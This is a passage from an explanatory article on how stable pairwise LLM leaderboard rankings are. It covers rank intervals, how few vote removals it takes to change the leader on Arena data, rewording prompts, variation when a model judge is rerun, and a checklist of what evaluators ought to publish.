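best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval on the text board ran from 1,517 to 1,537 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 1,515 to 1,525. Because the intervals overlap, Argon's best rank is first and Carbon's worst rank is second or lower, depending on the other models.

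The rank spread is conservative for any single pair, so two models can have overlapping spreads even when the votes clearly separate them. For example, intervals of ± 10 and ± 5 stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 15 points apart, while a direct test of the difference needs about 11 points if the errors are independent. Across a whole table, though, the spread can understate the uncertainty. If each interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true score, about 21 of the 427 models on the text board will have true scores outside their intervals.

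To see the spread under another tie rule, readers can recode the votes and run them through LMArena's open-source code, which calculates both ratings and intervals.

### Removing a few influential votes

An evaluator can also check how few votes would have to be removed to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that support the leader most, and refit the Bradley–Terry model to check whether the order changes. A change confirms that removing those votes is enough, but if the order stays the same, a smaller or better-chosen set might still change it.

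In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model treats such losses as very unlikely, so each one lowers a model's score more than a loss to a close rival would.

The researchers repeated the test on other data and also applied it to ranks based on intervals, which allow several models to share first place. In that version, the result counts as changed if any model joins or leaves the group in first place.

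| Votes | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The two-vote result shows that the top two models were almost level and that two odd votes could decide which came first, so someone choosing between them should have ignored the order. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told The Decoder (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*) that the voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

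Huang and colleagues chose the two decisive votes after seeing the result, and accidental losses wouldn't be selected that way. When they deleted 1 percent of the votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, it stayed the same in all 100. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the whole table was unreliable, or that losing any two votes would change it. They also don't claim that the two votes were invalid, so the ranking without them isn't a correction of the original.

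This test measures how few votes would have to be removed to reverse a lead, not how likely the lead is to be luck. Suppose A beats B in 510,000 of a million comparisons. The lead is 20 standard errors, so it can't be luck, but removing 20,001 of A's wins, just over 2 percent of all votes, would reverse it. In the invented example with 300 verdicts, removing five of A's wins over B would put B ahead under half credit.

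A ranking that survives this test can still depend on conventions. MT-bench had to lose 2.7 percent of its data, the largest share of any data set, before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 as leader. Yet the same two models changed places when Liu and colleagues corrected MT-bench verdicts for position bias, although those verdicts came from model judges. Huang's team suggest that expert voters and carefully designed questions made MT-bench robust. Another likely reason is that it compares only six models, with wider gaps between some of them.

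Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes or adding nine changed which model ranked first. Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

Their search had to remove five votes to change the leader, while Huang's removed two. On the web development votes, theirs removed 179 and Huang's removed 18. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of removals that would change the leader, and an evaluator shouldn't use these counts to rank leaderboards by reliability unless the same search method produced them.

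Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move far enough ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty random changes to the Arena votes hardly affected the ranking.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Without the most influential model and its 6.2 percent of the votes, 28 other models in the Arena data changed rank, one of them by ten places. The choice of which models to include is also a convention, so an evaluator can refit the ranking leaving out one model at a time and report the largest change.

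### Rewording prompts and rerunning the judge

The exact wording of a prompt is another choice that could easily be different. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each MT-Bench question. Twenty models answered every version, and two model judges compared all 190 pairs of answers to each version. The researchers then discarded the versions that produced the most cycles and ranked the models using the rest.

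They measured the distance between each ranking and Arena's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed), averaged over eight subject areas.

| Data used for the ranking | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Wordings with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Using several wordings helped a little and filtering them helped more, though filtering wasn't the best method in every subject. Filtering by cycles is also a choice, and it is risky in a robustness check because it discards evidence that a single ranking may not fit the models. A model that is unusually good at one kind of question can cause real cycles. An evaluator who only wants to know whether wording matters can skip the filter, rank the models separately with each set of paraphrases, and report how much the ranks change.

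A model judge may change its verdicts when rerun on the same prompts and answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, in both orders. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means the models are level. Yet between any two runs, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2 percent of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and they went in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancelled out in the total.

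A shift of one point can still change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. When Yorke compared GPT-4.1 mini with 27 other models, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

Yorke also tried eight versions of the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1 mini averaged between 53.0 and 53.9 in the four versions that let the judge reason before its verdict, and between 49.4 and 49.9 in the four that required only a verdict label. It leads with the first four versions and is level or very slightly behind with the others. One reason is that the judge called far more ties when it gave only a label, 43.5 percent compared with 18.5 percent under the default instructions. The label-only version of the default instructions also left out other guidance, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause.

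Unchanged reruns are the right baseline for judging the effect of a different setup. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9 percent of outcomes differed from the default runs, but roughly 20 percent differ even when the instructions stay the same. The new criteria therefore account for only about 6.7 points of the difference. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance and running each one at least twice.

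### A published example

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) includes more of these checks than most benchmark papers. Seven models built interactive data dashboards for 120 tasks, and each task also had a human-made dashboard. A judge model compared the dashboards in pairs. GPT-5.5 came first and the human dashboards second.

| Check | Effect on the order of the eight systems |
|---|---|
| Thurstone model or average win rate instead of Bradley–Terry | None |
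| Equal weight for every task | None |
| Equal weight for every topic | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash swap places |
| Leaving out one topic at a time | No system moves more than two places |
| A different judge, on a sample of 560 pairs | 2 of 28 pairs change order |

The first check was easy to pass because every pair of systems had been compared almost equally often. Changing the judge was a harder test because it could have produced a very different ranking. The two models that swapped places had overlapping intervals, so their order was already uncertain before anyone changed the weights.

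Wang and Deng also bootstrapped by task, because the 28 comparisons on each task all use the same eight dashboards. The resulting intervals for GPT-5.5 and the human dashboards overlapped. In another check, they made 300 random draws of 100 tasks from the 120, and GPT-5.5 came first every time. Each draw contains five-sixths of the original tasks, so the draws mostly repeat the same evidence, and the overlapping intervals are a better guide to whether GPT-5.5 would still lead on new tasks.

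The paper leaves ties out of the ranking and does not report testing any other tie rule. This hardly matters here. If each pair of systems was compared once on every task, there were 3,360 comparisons, and the ranking includes 3,325 of them. At most 35 could have been ties, too few to reorder systems more than about two points apart.

### What to publish

Readers can check whether a result survives other reasonable choices only if the evaluator publishes the counts. The most useful item is a table of wins, ties and losses for every pair of models, split by which model's answer came first. With that table, anyone can apply another tie rule, measure position bias or change the anchor.

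| What to publish | Warning sign when it is missing |
|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses for each pair, by answer order | The report gives only ratings, or one percentage per model |
| The replies the judge could give and the rule for ties | Two models' scores against each other add up to more than 100 percent, or the text says "matches or beats" |
| The judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and how often its verdicts change on a rerun | The report names the judge only as "an LLM" or "experts" |
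| The anchor, or how often each pair met | The report claims that A beats B, but both met only a third model |
| Scores before and after each adjustment | Only a "debiased" or "controlled" score appears |
| The number of prompts and what the bootstrap resampled | A very small ± figure comes from thousands of verdicts on a few dozen prompts |
| The planned rule and every alternative tried | The tie rule or threshold differs from the one in the developer's previous report |

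A missing item doesn't prove that a result is bad. A developer may have a good reason to change a rule between reports, for example, but should then recalculate the older scores under the new rule. Arena did much of this when it changed how its leaderboard for AI agents measures command-line mistakes. It explained the new measure, warned that many models had shifted, and promised to release past scores recalculated the same way.

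Privacy can limit what an evaluator releases, since prompts may contain personal details. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A table of counts contains no prompts, so privacy is rarely a reason to withhold it. A table for 20 models needs only 190 rows, one for each pair.
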